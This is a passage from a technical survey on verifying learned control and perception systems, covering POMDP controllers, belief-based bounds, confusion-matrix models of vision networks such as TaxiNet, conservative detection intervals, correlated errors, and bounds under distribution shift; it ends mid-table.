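Even for safety, no algorithm can always decide whether any policy stays safe with a probability above a given threshold α. However, Chakraborty and colleagues proved that if such a policy exists, so does a finite-state controller that meets the same threshold. Their proof uses the situations in which a policy knows enough to stay safe with certainty from then on. The probability of staying safe forever without reaching one of these situations is zero, so the original policy must reach one with a probability above α within some finite number of steps d. The controller remembers its history for d steps and, if it has reached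 such a situation, switches to a simple policy that is certain to stay safe from there.

A program could therefore list all finite-state controllers and check each one. It will eventually find a good controller if one exists, but may run forever if none does.

### Beliefs as states

The policy's history grows with every step, but it can be condensed into a belief, which gives the probability of each state in light of the history. After action a and observation z, the new belief in a state s′ that has this observation is

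b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s)·P(s, a, s′) / P(z | b, a),

where P(z | b, a) is the total probability of observing z. States with a different observation get probability 0.

Take the delivery vehicle at the start of a trip, when its belief in ice is 0.02. It drives one step at normal speed, keeps driving and feels a slip. The probability of this on an icy road is 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.0054, and on a dry road it is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.00882. The new belief in ice is

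0.0054 / (0.0054 + 0.00882) = 0.38.

A second slip in the next step would raise the belief to 0.95, while no slip would lower it to 0.30. A monitor can use the same update to raise an alarm. Both uses require the right starting belief, and 0.02 would be wrong in a colder town.

Treating each belief as a state produces the belief MDP. An action leads from belief b to one of several others, depending on the observation z, which has probability P(z | b, a). Nothing is hidden in this MDP, since the policy can always calculate its belief. Its best policy needs no memory beyond the current belief and performs exactly as well as the best observation-based policy in the original POMDP. However, there may be infinitely many beliefs. For the vehicle, almost every new combination of slips and quiet steps gives a different belief.

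### Upper and lower bounds

Bork and colleagues keep a finite set of beliefs and replace every other belief with a mixture of these. Suppose the vehicle must choose between two routes when it assigns probability b = 0.4 to the road being icy. On the short route, it arrives safely with probability 1 if the road is dry and 0.5 if it is icy. On the long route, it arrives safely with probability 0.8 in either case. The best achievable probability of arriving safely is the larger of 1 − 0.5b and 0.8, which is 0.8 for b = 0.4.

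Now suppose the program has stored only the two beliefs "certainly dry" and "certainly icy". It replaces the belief of 0.4 by a lottery in which the vehicle learns that the road is icy with probability 0.4 and that it is dry with probability 0.6. The vehicle would take the long route in one case and the short route in the other, so the program calculates

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.92.

This bound is too high but still valid, because additional information can never make the best policy worse. If the program also stores the belief 0.5, it can replace the belief 0.4 with a lottery that approximates it more closely, with weight 0.8 on the belief 0.5 and 0.2 on "certainly dry". The bound then falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84.

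The program can also stop exploring at some beliefs and assign each an optimistic value, equal to what a policy that sees the full state would achieve from there on average. The resulting MDP is finite, and Storm solves it. If the bound is too loose, the program adds beliefs where the approximation is poor, explores further, and solves the new MDP. Any observation-based policy gives a lower bound on the same quantity, because the best such policy does at least as well.

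Bork and colleagues tested this on a navigation task in which a vehicle must reach a target and refuel on the way, without observing its own position. The table gives the best bounds they reported for three sizes.

| States | Best policy with full view | Best policy using observations |
|---|---|---|
| 208 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 470 | 0.99 | 0.45–0.58 |
| 892 | 1.00 | 0.43–0.83 |

The program solved the smallest model exactly after 59 refinements but ran out of memory on the other two. An analysis that ignored partial observability would have given far too optimistic results for all three. The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, however. A model of a cryptographic protocol with 1,972 states had only finitely many reachable beliefs, and Storm found the exact answer in under four seconds.

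Because of the undecidability result, the two bounds are not guaranteed to meet in general. Fijalkow and colleagues identified a class of POMDPs in which an algorithm can always bring the bounds as close together as desired. They call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state, so once the state is known, every later state can be determined from the actions and observations that follow.

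The delivery vehicle belongs to this class because its road stays icy or dry for the whole trip and everything else is visible. So does any system whose only hidden state is a fixed condition, such as a fault present from the start. If ice could form or melt unobserved during the trip, the POMDP would no longer qualify, because the vehicle could become uncertain again after determining that the road was dry.

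Their algorithm explores the belief MDP as a tree and maintains a lower and an upper bound. The hard part is showing that it stops, since a policy might keep gathering information forever. They proved that wherever a policy can stay indefinitely, either continued observation identifies the relevant hidden condition with ever greater confidence, or only finitely many beliefs can occur. The algorithm can handle both cases.

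### From a recurrent network to a finite controller

Learned policies for POMDPs are often recurrent neural networks, whose memory is a list of numbers updated at each step. These numbers vary continuously, so a model checker cannot list all combinations of memory and environment state. Sampling still works, but an exact result requires a policy with finite memory.

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extract such a policy from the network:

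1. They train the network on sequences of observations and actions. The actions come from a simple method that first solves the task as if the state were visible and then weights the results by the current belief.
2. They insert a small additional network that compresses the memory into B units, each with the value −1, 0 or 1. The memory then has at most 3ᴮ different values, and each of these becomes a node of a finite-state controller.
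3. They run the modified network in the POMDP and record which node follows which, and which actions the network prefers in each.
4. A model checker combines the controller with the POMDP and computes the probability of the property.

If the controller fails, the model checker also identifies the critical states, from which the controller performs badly. The program then checks how random the controller's choices are in those states. Nearly random choices suggest that the network was trained on too few similar cases, so the program adds training data that starts from these states. If the choices are clear but wrong, the program increases B to give the controller more memory. In an example with five states, three of which look the same, a one-node controller that always goes up reaches the target with probability 1/3. Its choices are not random, so the program adds memory, and a two-node controller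 that alternates between up and down meets the required probability of 0.9.

In their largest experiments, a robot that could see only its immediate surroundings had to cross a grid without hitting fixed obstacles or a moving one. The table shows the probability of success and the computation time.

| Grid | States | PRISM | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 333 | 0.84 (74 s) | 0.80 (123 s) |
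| 4 × 4 | 1,088 | 0.93 (1,035 s) | 0.92 (160 s) |
| 5 × 5 | 2,725 | out of memory | 0.95 (312 s) |
| 20 × 20 | 798,040 | out of memory | 0.98 (8,173 s) |
| 30 × 30 | 4,045,840 | out of memory | 0.97 (61,350 s) |

The extracted controllers are not always optimal, as the smallest grid shows, and the method may fail to find a controller that meets the requirement even if one exists. But the probability it computes for a controller is exact for the model, apart from the usual small numerical error.

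This probability applies to the controller, and Carr and colleagues state that the guarantee does not directly carry over to the network, because the controller's compressed memory only approximates the network's. The network might distinguish two histories that the controller treats as the same, and act differently after them. If both policies are deterministic, their violation probabilities differ by at most the probability that they disagree at some point in a run. An engineer could estimate the probability of disagreement by running them side by side, but that takes about as many runs as testing the network directly and also gives only a statistical guarantee. It is simpler to deploy the controller. Chakraborty and colleagues write that methods of this type provide no formal guarantees, which is correct for the network but not for the extracted controller.

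### Sampling to propose, model checking to decide

Chakraborty and colleagues combine the two approaches differently. Their program uses sampling only to find a promising controller, then checks that controller with a model checker. The sampler is DESPOT, a planner that takes a history, simulates possible continuations and returns the action with the best estimated result.

The program queries DESPOT for the best action after various short histories and records the actions in a table. It merges histories that lead to the same actions in all the continuations tried so far into one memory node, so the table defines a finite-state controller. Storm then computes the controller's probability of staying safe. If this probability is above the threshold α, the program returns the controller. Otherwise Storm supplies a set of unsafe paths whose total probability is too high, and the program searches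 them for a point where the controller and DESPOT choose different actions. It uses this disagreement to extend the table and build a better controller. If there is no disagreement, the fault is in DESPOT's own policy, and the program reports failure.

One example is a robot on a grid four cells wide that sees only the color of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. It must avoid certain cells and the edge of the grid with probability above 0.7. The first controller has a single node and always moves right. The model checker Storm rejects it because four successful moves take the robot off the grid, and this path alone has probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, above the 0.3 allowed. The second controller has four nodes. It moves right three times and then goes back and forth between two safe cells. This works with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so Storm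 accepts it.

Storm checks each controller against the full model before it is accepted, so sampling errors can only make the search fail or take longer. They cannot make an accepted controller unsafe. DESPOT, for example, discounts results by a factor of 0.95 per step, so an accident after 100 steps counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one. It may produce a policy that does too little to prevent late accidents, but Storm does not discount those accidents when it checks the policy.

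The search is certain to succeed only if DESPOT's policy meets the threshold with a small margin and is regular, meaning that a finite-state controller can reproduce it. Some finite-state controller meets the threshold whenever it is achievable, but DESPOT may follow a policy that no finite-state controller can reproduce, and the program might then never stop.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared their program with Storm's belief exploration and with PAYNT, a tool that searches systematically through controllers of increasing size. Each tool had a limit of ten minutes, and the table shows some of the results. In the hallway, the robot has to move right 50 times and then down. In the card games, the player draws from a deck of five kinds of card and has to guess which card is missing or duplicated.

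| Task | α | New method | PAYNT | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random 20 × 20 grids | 0.2 | 5 solved (7 s) | 5 solved (0.01 s) | none |
| The same grids | 0.5 | none | 4 solved (0.01 s) | none |
| Hallway | 0.99 | 139 s | failed | 1 s |
| Missing card | 0.5 | 45 s | failed | 8 s |
| Duplicated card | 0.5 | failed | failed | 93 s |

PAYNT did well when one memory node was enough, but failed when the controller had to count or keep track of many cards. Storm did well on those tasks but could not guarantee safety on the grids, even after exploring millions of beliefs. The new method solved tasks of both types, but wherever it succeeded in this comparison, one of the other tools also met the threshold and was faster.

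Its clearest advantage is that it produces small controllers. In a version of the duplicated-card game with four kinds of card, Storm's solution covered 2,526 beliefs. The new method used that solution in place of DESPOT and produced a controller with 108 nodes. Such a controller needs only a table lookup at each step, whereas running DESPOT on the deployed system would require new simulations for every action.

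## Probabilistic models of learned perception

The policies in the previous section received simple observations, such as wheel slip. Many learned systems use a camera instead. A neural network turns each image into an estimate of the state, for example "left of the center line", and a controller acts on the estimate. To calculate how often such a system fails, a model checker needs the probability of each estimate in each state.

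These probabilities are hard to derive from the design of the system. A camera on a vehicle in the same position records different images depending on the light, the weather and dirt on the lens, and no known equation describes how those images are distributed. The network is also large, with 24 layers and 216,000 input values per image in the taxiing system described below.

An exact analysis is possible if the network classifies the state itself instead of an image. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos et al., 2023) relies on such a network dividing a continuous state space into finitely many regions with one output each. The same state must therefore always produce the same output, which isn't true of a camera.

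A generative network can also replace the camera, producing an image from the state and a few numbers for conditions such as lighting. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) took this approach in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. For an emergency-braking task with grayscale images of only 32 × 32 pixels, they needed 1,043 GPU-hours to decide every part of the state space. The result holds for the generated images, but no formal guarantee connects them to the camera's images.

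It is much cheaper to treat the camera and the network as a single black box and count its errors.

### The confusion matrix as a model

Developers routinely test a classifier on labeled images and count, for each true class, how often the network gives each answer. The resulting table is a confusion matrix. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, give this one for an airplane's heading relative to the center line of a taxiway:

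| True heading | Network reads "straight" | "Left" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by the total of its row gives a probability. When an airplane is heading straight, the network estimates its heading as straight with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675, as left with probability 0.304 and as right with probability 0.021.

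These probabilities replace the camera and the network in the closed loop. In each step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the true state, the controller picks an action from it, and the action moves the airplane to its next true state. If α(s, e) is the probability of estimate e in state s, the probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum of α(s, e) over all estimates e that make the controller choose an action leading to s′. The result is an ordinary Markov chain whose size does not depend on the size of the network.

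The model is a table with a separate row of output probabilities for each state, because overall accuracy depends on how often each state occurs in the test set. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) points out that a new controller changes which states a system visits, but not the probability of each output in a given state. An engineer can therefore reuse the table with a different controller.

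### The TaxiNet study

Păsăreanu and colleagues first used this idea to design controllers. In 2023 they used it to analyze the safety of an experimental Boeing system that keeps an airplane on the center line of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, estimates the airplane's position and heading. They divided position into five categories and heading into three, then used 11,108 images to build one confusion matrix for position and another for heading. The network got the position category right in 62% of the images and the heading category right in 70%.

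They checked two properties, that the airplane never leaves the taxiway (more than 8 meters from the center line) and that it never turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The airplane starts on the center line, heading straight. The following sequence shows how misreadings can take it off the taxiway:

1. The controller turns right if it believes that the airplane is on the center line but heading left, which has probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. Other misreadings add 0.010, for a total of 0.266. The airplane is now right of the center line and heading right.
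2. With probability 0.199, the controller fails to correct this and goes straight, which takes the airplane to the far right.
3. With probability 0.172, it goes straight again, and the airplane leaves the taxiway.

The product of the three probabilities is 0.009. Solving the published chain shows that this sequence accounts for nearly all of the risk of leaving the taxiway within three moves. The probability of turning too far within three moves is 0.017. Within nine moves, the probability of leaving the taxiway rises to about 0.07, and the probability of turning too far rises to about 0.09.

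Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, a set of rules that reject an image if the network's internal activity resembles its activity during earlier bad estimates. The system then takes another image, and aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images, and the network was more accurate on the rest. In the chain built from the remaining images, the probabilities after three moves fall to 0.004 and 0.008, less than half their original values.

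These figures do not describe the risk of a real airplane. The model has only five positions, and one wrong turn moves the airplane into the next one. It also treats errors in position and heading as independent, even within a single image. The study is more useful for comparing designs, such as the system with and without the guard.

### Uncertain frequencies and uneven accuracy

The chain uses the measured frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. For an airplane far to the left of the center line, the data contained only 398 images, and the network classified 152 of them as "center". The frequency is 0.382, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.43.

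Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to convert the counts into a confidence interval for the safety result. Within a two-hour limit, FACT could not analyze more than three moves. Even for three moves, they removed every transition that did not occur in the data, such as reading "right" when the airplane is heading left. Such transitions may be rare rather than impossible, but removing them in a smaller test barely changed the result.

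More images would narrow these intervals, but each discrete state covers a range of real positions, and the network may work well in one part of the range and poorly in another. The frequency is an average over the positions in the data, so it can be wrong for a new controller that keeps the airplane near the edge of the range, however many images it comes from. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) acknowledges this problem and avoids it by assuming that the discrete state and the current environment condition fully determine the probabilities. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead uses held-out data to bound the perception error, with bounds that vary by state.

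### Conservative intervals

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address both problems within a probabilistic model. In their main example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle. In each frame, a network either detects the obstacle or misses it, and the car can brake only after a detection. They construct the model as follows:

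1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into m bins and sort the labeled images into them.
2. They calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin. For an overall error probability of α, each interval may fail with probability α/m. With 50 bins and 95% overall confidence, each interval therefore needs 99.9% confidence.
3. They fit a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S, to all the data. It gives an estimated detection probability for every distance. The difference δ between its highest and lowest values in a bin shows how much the probability changes there, and they extend the bin's interval by δ at both ends.
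4. They combine the intervals with a model of the car and its controller. The result is an interval MDP, for which PRISM calculates the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a collision.

The interval from the second step covers the average detection probability in the bin. The true probability at any distance in the bin differs from this average by at most the gap between the bin's highest and lowest true probabilities. If δ is at least as large as this gap, the extended interval covers the true probability at every distance in the bin.

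The division by m is easy to overlook. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) builds a similar interval model for a car that has to climb a hill. The published algorithm divides the error budget among the 11 possible readings in a bin, but not among the 1,073 bins. At 95% confidence, up to about 50 bins could then be expected to have at least one interval that misses the true probability. The model also does not allow for changes within a bin.

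### Choosing the size of the bins

Small bins contain few images, so their Clopper-Pearson intervals are wide. In large bins, the detection probability changes more, so δ is larger. Suppose that an engineer has 10,000 images spread evenly over distances from 5 to 55 meters, and that the detection probability at distance d is

p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(d − 35))).

Cleaveland and colleagues used this curve for their simulated detector. It falls from 0.95 at 5 meters to 0.5 at 35 meters and 0.18 at 50 meters. The table shows approximate values for the bin that starts at 35 meters, assuming a perfectly fitted curve and 95% confidence over all bins.

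| Bin width | Images in the bin | Sampling error | Extension δ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 100 | ±0.169 | ±0.012 | ±0.18 |
| 1 m | 200 | ±0.116 | ±0.025 | ±0.14 |
| 2 m | 400 | ±0.077 | ±0.050 | ±0.13 |
| 5 m | 1,000 | ±0.044 | ±0.122 | ±0.17 |
| 10 m | 2,000 | ±0.028 | ±0.231 | ±0.26 |

A bin width of about 2 meters is best here. With more images, the best width would be smaller, but each additional bin makes the model larger and slower to check.

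### The emergency-braking experiments

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method first with the simulated detector and then with the widely used object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. In both tests, the car started 50 meters from the obstacle at 20 meters per second.

The data for the CARLA model came from 500 drives toward a red Toyota Prius at a constant 6 meters per second, which produced 181,000 images. The full braking system was then run 500 times to measure its actual crash rate. It crashed in 330 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the crash probability, or 0.30 to 0.38 for the probability of staying safe.

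The table compares the full method with three simpler ones, showing when each method's range for the safety probability contained the true value. Even the method that uses plain frequencies produces a range, because the model of the car's movement is itself approximate.

| Method | Simulated detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain frequencies | Similar to intervals without extension | Never |
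| Clopper-Pearson intervals without extension | Only with very small bins | Only with small bins |
| Fitted curve and its own confidence interval | Nearly the same result as the true curve | Not with small bins |
| Full method | All bin widths | All bin widths |

All three simpler methods are therefore unreliable for a safety claim. The fitted curve did well with the simulated detector only because that detector follows a logistic curve exactly, which we have no reason to expect of real detectors.

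The full method needs wide ranges to be reliable, especially for large bins. In the simulated case, Cleaveland and colleagues found that 70% of the extension was still enough, but an engineer could not have known this without the true answer.

The 500 braking runs are themselves an SMC experiment, and they gave a narrow interval without a perception model. Unlike those runs, the images remain useful if the braking rule or starting speed changes. This assumes that the detector performs equally well at 6 and 20 meters per second, and while the car is braking.

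### What the fitted curve has to guarantee

The proof assumes that δ, calculated from the fitted curve, is at least as large as the true change in detection probability within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues write that this largely held in their experiments and leave a theoretical investigation to future work.

The assumption can fail because a logistic curve in one variable only rises or only falls. Suppose the detection probability is 0.9 between 21 and 25 meters but only 0.2 between 20 and 21, where the obstacle blends into a shadow. The average for the whole bin is 0.76. With 4,300 images and a curve that changes by 0.05 within the bin, the extended interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.83 and excludes both true values. More images would only tighten the interval around 0.76, but smaller bins would reveal the drop.

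The engineer also estimates the curve from data, so its slope may be too small by chance. The confidence level 1 − α does not account for this error. An engineer who suspects either problem can compare the curve with the frequencies in much narrower bins, if those bins contain enough images.

### Errors in successive frames

All of these probabilistic models draw a new perception result in each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In these models, a car that misses the obstacle in one frame is therefore no more likely to miss it in the next frame at the same distance. But the causes of a miss, such as glare or an unusual object, often last for many frames. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) argued early on that detector outputs are correlated through features of the environment that the model omits.

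Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give an example from KITTI, a collection of recordings from real streets. A tracking program had followed a car for some time and was 99.9% certain that it existed. The detector then missed the car in three consecutive frames before finding it again. If each miss is independent and has probability 0.05, the probability that the car still exists after the three misses is only

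(0.999 × 0.05³) / (0.999 × 0.05³ + 0.001) = 0.11.

In a model where misses tend to persist, it is 0.875. Motro and Ghosh added this persistence to their tracker, and its performance improved notably with all three detectors they tested. This is good evidence that errors in real recordings are correlated, but it does not show how strongly they affect the safety of a whole system.

Dependence between misses can greatly increase the probability that a vehicle never detects an obstacle. *Persistent self-supervised learning principle* (2016) considers a vehicle that gets 30 images of an obstacle and detects it in each with probability 0.95. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing it every time is 0.05³⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹. In an illustrative model where each result tends to repeat the previous one, the probability is 0.0018.

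In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) made a self-driving system in a simulator lose sight of the vehicle ahead for periods of varying length. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short. With a jaywalking pedestrian, however, frequent tracking losses were dangerous even when the system detected the pedestrian in every frame, because it could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed. A per-frame error rate is therefore not enough to judge safety. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, likewise calls for an explicit link between errors in single frames and the sequences of errors that cause hazards.

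Correlation affects the models above in several ways:

- *The intervals may be too narrow.* The 181,000 CARLA images come from 500 runs, so a 5-meter bin contains about nine images from each run. If those nine always gave the same result, the bin would hold 500 independent results instead of about 4,300, and its Clopper-Pearson interval should be about three times as wide.
- *The probability of a sequence may be wrong.* The TaxiNet calculation multiplied 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172 as if the airplane got a fresh chance of a correct reading after each move. If the same glare distorts all three images, the true probability could be much higher or lower than 0.009.
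- *Repeated attempts may not help.* The TaxiNet guard rejects an image with probability 0.179. Ten independent rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million, so the system almost never aborts in the model. In fog, all ten images might fail.

Interval models offer only limited protection. Scarbro and Mangal let the perception probabilities take any value within their intervals at each step, as an interval MDP does. This covers a long period of fog if the intervals include the detection probabilities in fog, but with enough data they usually exclude them, as they did with the hidden fault in the learned chain. The analysis by Akinwande and colleagues avoids this weakness. It also allows conditions to change at every step, but it requires safety under every sequence of conditions, including one in which they never change.

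A probabilistic model can account for lasting conditions if they are part of the state. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification* uses a separate perception model for each environment condition, and Motro and Ghosh add a hidden variable that records whether an object is currently detectable. Both approaches need data on how long each condition lasts, which a collection of unrelated images cannot provide. If nobody knows which conditions matter, the alternative is to sample complete runs in a simulator where glare, fog and similar conditions last as long as they would in reality.

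## From test conditions to deployment conditions

Suppose the delivery company sends its vehicle to a mountain town where 20% of runs are icy, compared with 2% in testing. As in the earlier example of the colder town, the policy and its observations on each kind of road stay the same, but the crash probability rises, this time from 0.00249 to

0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.0005 = 0.0204,

which is about eight times as high. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from the 100,000 test runs, 0.0022 to 0.0028, applies only to the test distribution, and more test runs would not change that.

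*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, therefore makes the test conditions part of the result. It defines a certificate as a lower confidence bound together with its assumptions and scope. The scope is the mix of missions, the model versions and how the components are connected. The certificate does not apply outside that scope, so the company needs additional knowledge to make a claim about the mountain town.

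### Mixtures of known conditions

If the test log records road conditions, the company can estimate the crash probability for each kind of road and weight the estimates by the new proportions. The log contains 200 crashes in 2,000 icy runs and 49 in 98,000 dry ones. Splitting the error budget equally between the two gives intervals of 0.085 to 0.116 on ice and 0.00035 to 0.00069 on dry roads. For the mountain town, the combined interval runs from 0.20 × 0.085 + 0.80 × 0.00035 = 0.017 to 0.20 × 0.116 + 0.80 × 0.00069 = 0.024. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 2,000 icy runs, so most additional simulations should use icy roads.

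Reweighting produces the same estimate in one step. The weight of each run is the share of its condition in deployment divided by its share in testing. An icy run has weight 0.20/0.02 = 10 and a dry one 0.80/0.98 = 0.82, so the estimate is

(10 × 200 + 0.82 × 49) / 100,000 = 0.0204.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests this approach for existing test cases that do not follow the expected distribution of operating conditions. The approach is most useful when there are many conditions, or a continuous one such as temperature, because a separate estimate for each condition would then have too few runs.

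The disadvantage is a loss of precision. The 100,000 reweighted test runs are worth only about 10,000 runs in the mountain town. The weighted scores are also no longer 0 or 1, so the Clopper-Pearson interval does not apply. Hoeffding's inequality does, but with a highest possible score of 10 it gives an interval from 0 to 0.063. (Importance sampling, a method for rare violations, uses weights too, but chooses the test distribution so that they improve precision.)

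If the company knows only that between 5% and 20% of runs will be icy, it can calculate the worst case. The crash probability rises steadily with the share of icy runs, so it is highest at 20%, where it reaches 0.0204. Without any limit on the share, the worst case is that every run is icy, which gives a crash probability of 0.10. For more than two conditions, a linear program can find the worst mixture within the known limits.

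A cruder bound works even if nobody recorded the conditions. If no condition is more than r times as common in deployment as in testing, the crash probability in deployment is at most r times that in testing, because each condition's contribution grows by at most a factor of r. For r = 10, the bound is 0.0249, not far above the true probability of 0.0204. The company still has to justify the factor of 10 for conditions it has not measured.

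All of these calculations assume that the crash probability on each kind of road is the same in both places. If the mountain roads are also steeper, the figure of 0.10 for ice no longer applies. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares the two kinds of change for classifiers that answer only when they are sufficiently certain. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose from 6.25% during calibration to 30%, the precision of the answers fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting restored it to 0.935, although the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. In another test, the correct outcomes changed while the distribution of inputs stayed the same, so weights calculated from the inputs could not help. Monitoring detected such changes slowly, catching a shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time after 2,000 checks.

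These methods also do not cover conditions that never occurred in testing. Without any icy test runs, the weight of an icy run would be 0.20/0, and no finite r would be large enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability that the next input will cause a failure unlike any seen so far. This bound can help a tester decide when to stop testing, but its basic form assumes that all inputs come from one distribution, so it does not carry over to a town with different weather.

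### Bright and dark taxiways

Conditions can also change during a run. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* examines such changes for the airplane network TaxiNet, using separate confusion matrices for bright and dark images. The network gets the heading right in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The table shows the counts for four of the 15 combinations of position and heading.

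| True state | Light | Read as centered, straight | Centered, heading left | Centered, heading right | Left of center, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered, straight | Bright | 964 | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| | Dark | 499 | 621 | 14 | 13 |
| Centered, heading left | Bright | 4 | 233 | 0 | 2 |
| | Dark | 1 | 473 | 0 | 3 |
| Centered, heading right | Bright | 3 | 1 | 258 | 0 |
| | Dark | 188 | 23 | 84 | 0 |
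| Left of center, straight | Bright | 45 | 39 | 3 | 475 |
| | Dark | 203 | 765 | 1 | 125 |

In the dark, the network classifies a centered airplane on a straight course as heading left more often than it classifies it correctly. It still recognizes nearly every airplane that is heading left. Its errors therefore tend in one direction, which makes them more dangerous than random errors because successive corrections add up instead of canceling out.

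The method treats 20 steps in one kind of light as a scenario. For each scenario, PRISM calculates a vector b, which contains the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far from each starting state, and a matrix A, which contains the probabilities of ending in each of the other states. For a bright scenario followed by a dark one, the error probabilities are

b_bright + A_bright · b_dark.

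The first term covers errors in the bright scenario, and the second covers airplanes that get through it but fail in the dark. PRISM needs to calculate A and b only once per scenario, and a program can then combine them in any order. The table shows the highest error probability for two sets of starting conditions, each of which must hold with probability at least 0.9.

| Light | Start centered and straight | Start within 4.8 m of the center line |
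|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| Pooled images | 0.307 | 0.462 |

The last row comes from a single confusion matrix for all images, as in the earlier TaxiNet study. Its figure of 0.307 is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and far too low for a dark one. It applies to an airplane for which the light changes at random at every step. The order of the scenarios also matters, especially after a poor start, probably because good light early on lets the airplane correct its position before it gets dark.

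If the order of the scenarios is unknown, the error probability can still be bounded. Suppose there is a set of starting distributions from which every scenario has an error probability of at most ε, and that the airplane's distribution after a scenario without an error is always in the same set. Then the error probability after k scenarios in any order is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Such a set exists for ε = 0.01 if the light is always bright, and for ε = 0.306 if it may be bright or dark. After five scenarios, the bounds are 0.05 and 0.84.

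The second bound is too high to certify anything, but it holds for every sequence of bright and dark periods and needs no data on how often each occurs. The rule requires a complete list of conditions, with images for each, and assumes that the light changes only every 20 steps.

In a second case study, a simulated race car drives through a series of track segments. Its highest error probability is 0.069 for four right turns and 0.338 for four left turns. Tests on a clockwise loop would therefore be a poor guide to its safety on a counterclockwise one.

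### Bounds from the distance between distributions

If nobody can list the conditions, a limit on the overall difference between testing and deployment still bounds the increase in the probability of a violation. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) defines the total variation distance between two distributions as the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two. A violation is an event, so if the distance between the distributions of runs in testing and deployment is d, the probability of a violation is at most d higher in deployment.

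In the mountain town, icy runs are 18 percentage points more common and nothing else has changed, so d = 0.18. The bound is 0.00249 + 0.18 = 0.182, about nine times the true probability, because it must hold even if every additional icy run ends in a crash. This makes the bound nearly useless for rare violations. To show a crash probability below 0.005, the company would have to know that d is at most about 0.0025.

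Guarantees from conformal prediction lose the same amount. Conformal prediction uses a predictor's errors in past runs to set a limit on its error in the next one. With 500 past runs, for example, the next error has a probability of at least 0.8 of being no larger than the 401st smallest past error. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if the new distribution is within a total variation distance ρ of the old one, a guarantee of 1 − α falls to 1 − α − ρ.

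To keep the original guarantee, a program must use a higher limit on prediction error from the start. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, did this for simulated drones flying around obstacles. They changed the reference speed from 6 to 5.9 and estimated a distance of 0.172 between the resulting distributions of prediction errors. A guarantee of 0.8 then requires a level of 0.972 on the old data, so the limit becomes the 487th smallest of 500 errors rather than the 401st. At a distance of 0.2, which equals the allowed failure probability, no finite limit would be high enough.

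A speed change of less than 2% thus used up most of the allowance. Total variation distance does not account for how similar two runs are, so it counts two nearly identical flights as entirely different outcomes. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a small change in speed gives a small distance. However, this requires a limit on how strongly a small change can affect the result, and they derive a computable limit for linear systems. A score of 0 or 1 for a crash has no such limit in general, since a tiny change in position can turn a near miss into a collision.

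In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) calculated limits on prediction errors from simulated runs, then increased the random noise in the system without correcting the limits. The table shows how often the errors stayed within them.

| System | Assumed distance | Guarantee | Without correction | With correction |
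|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
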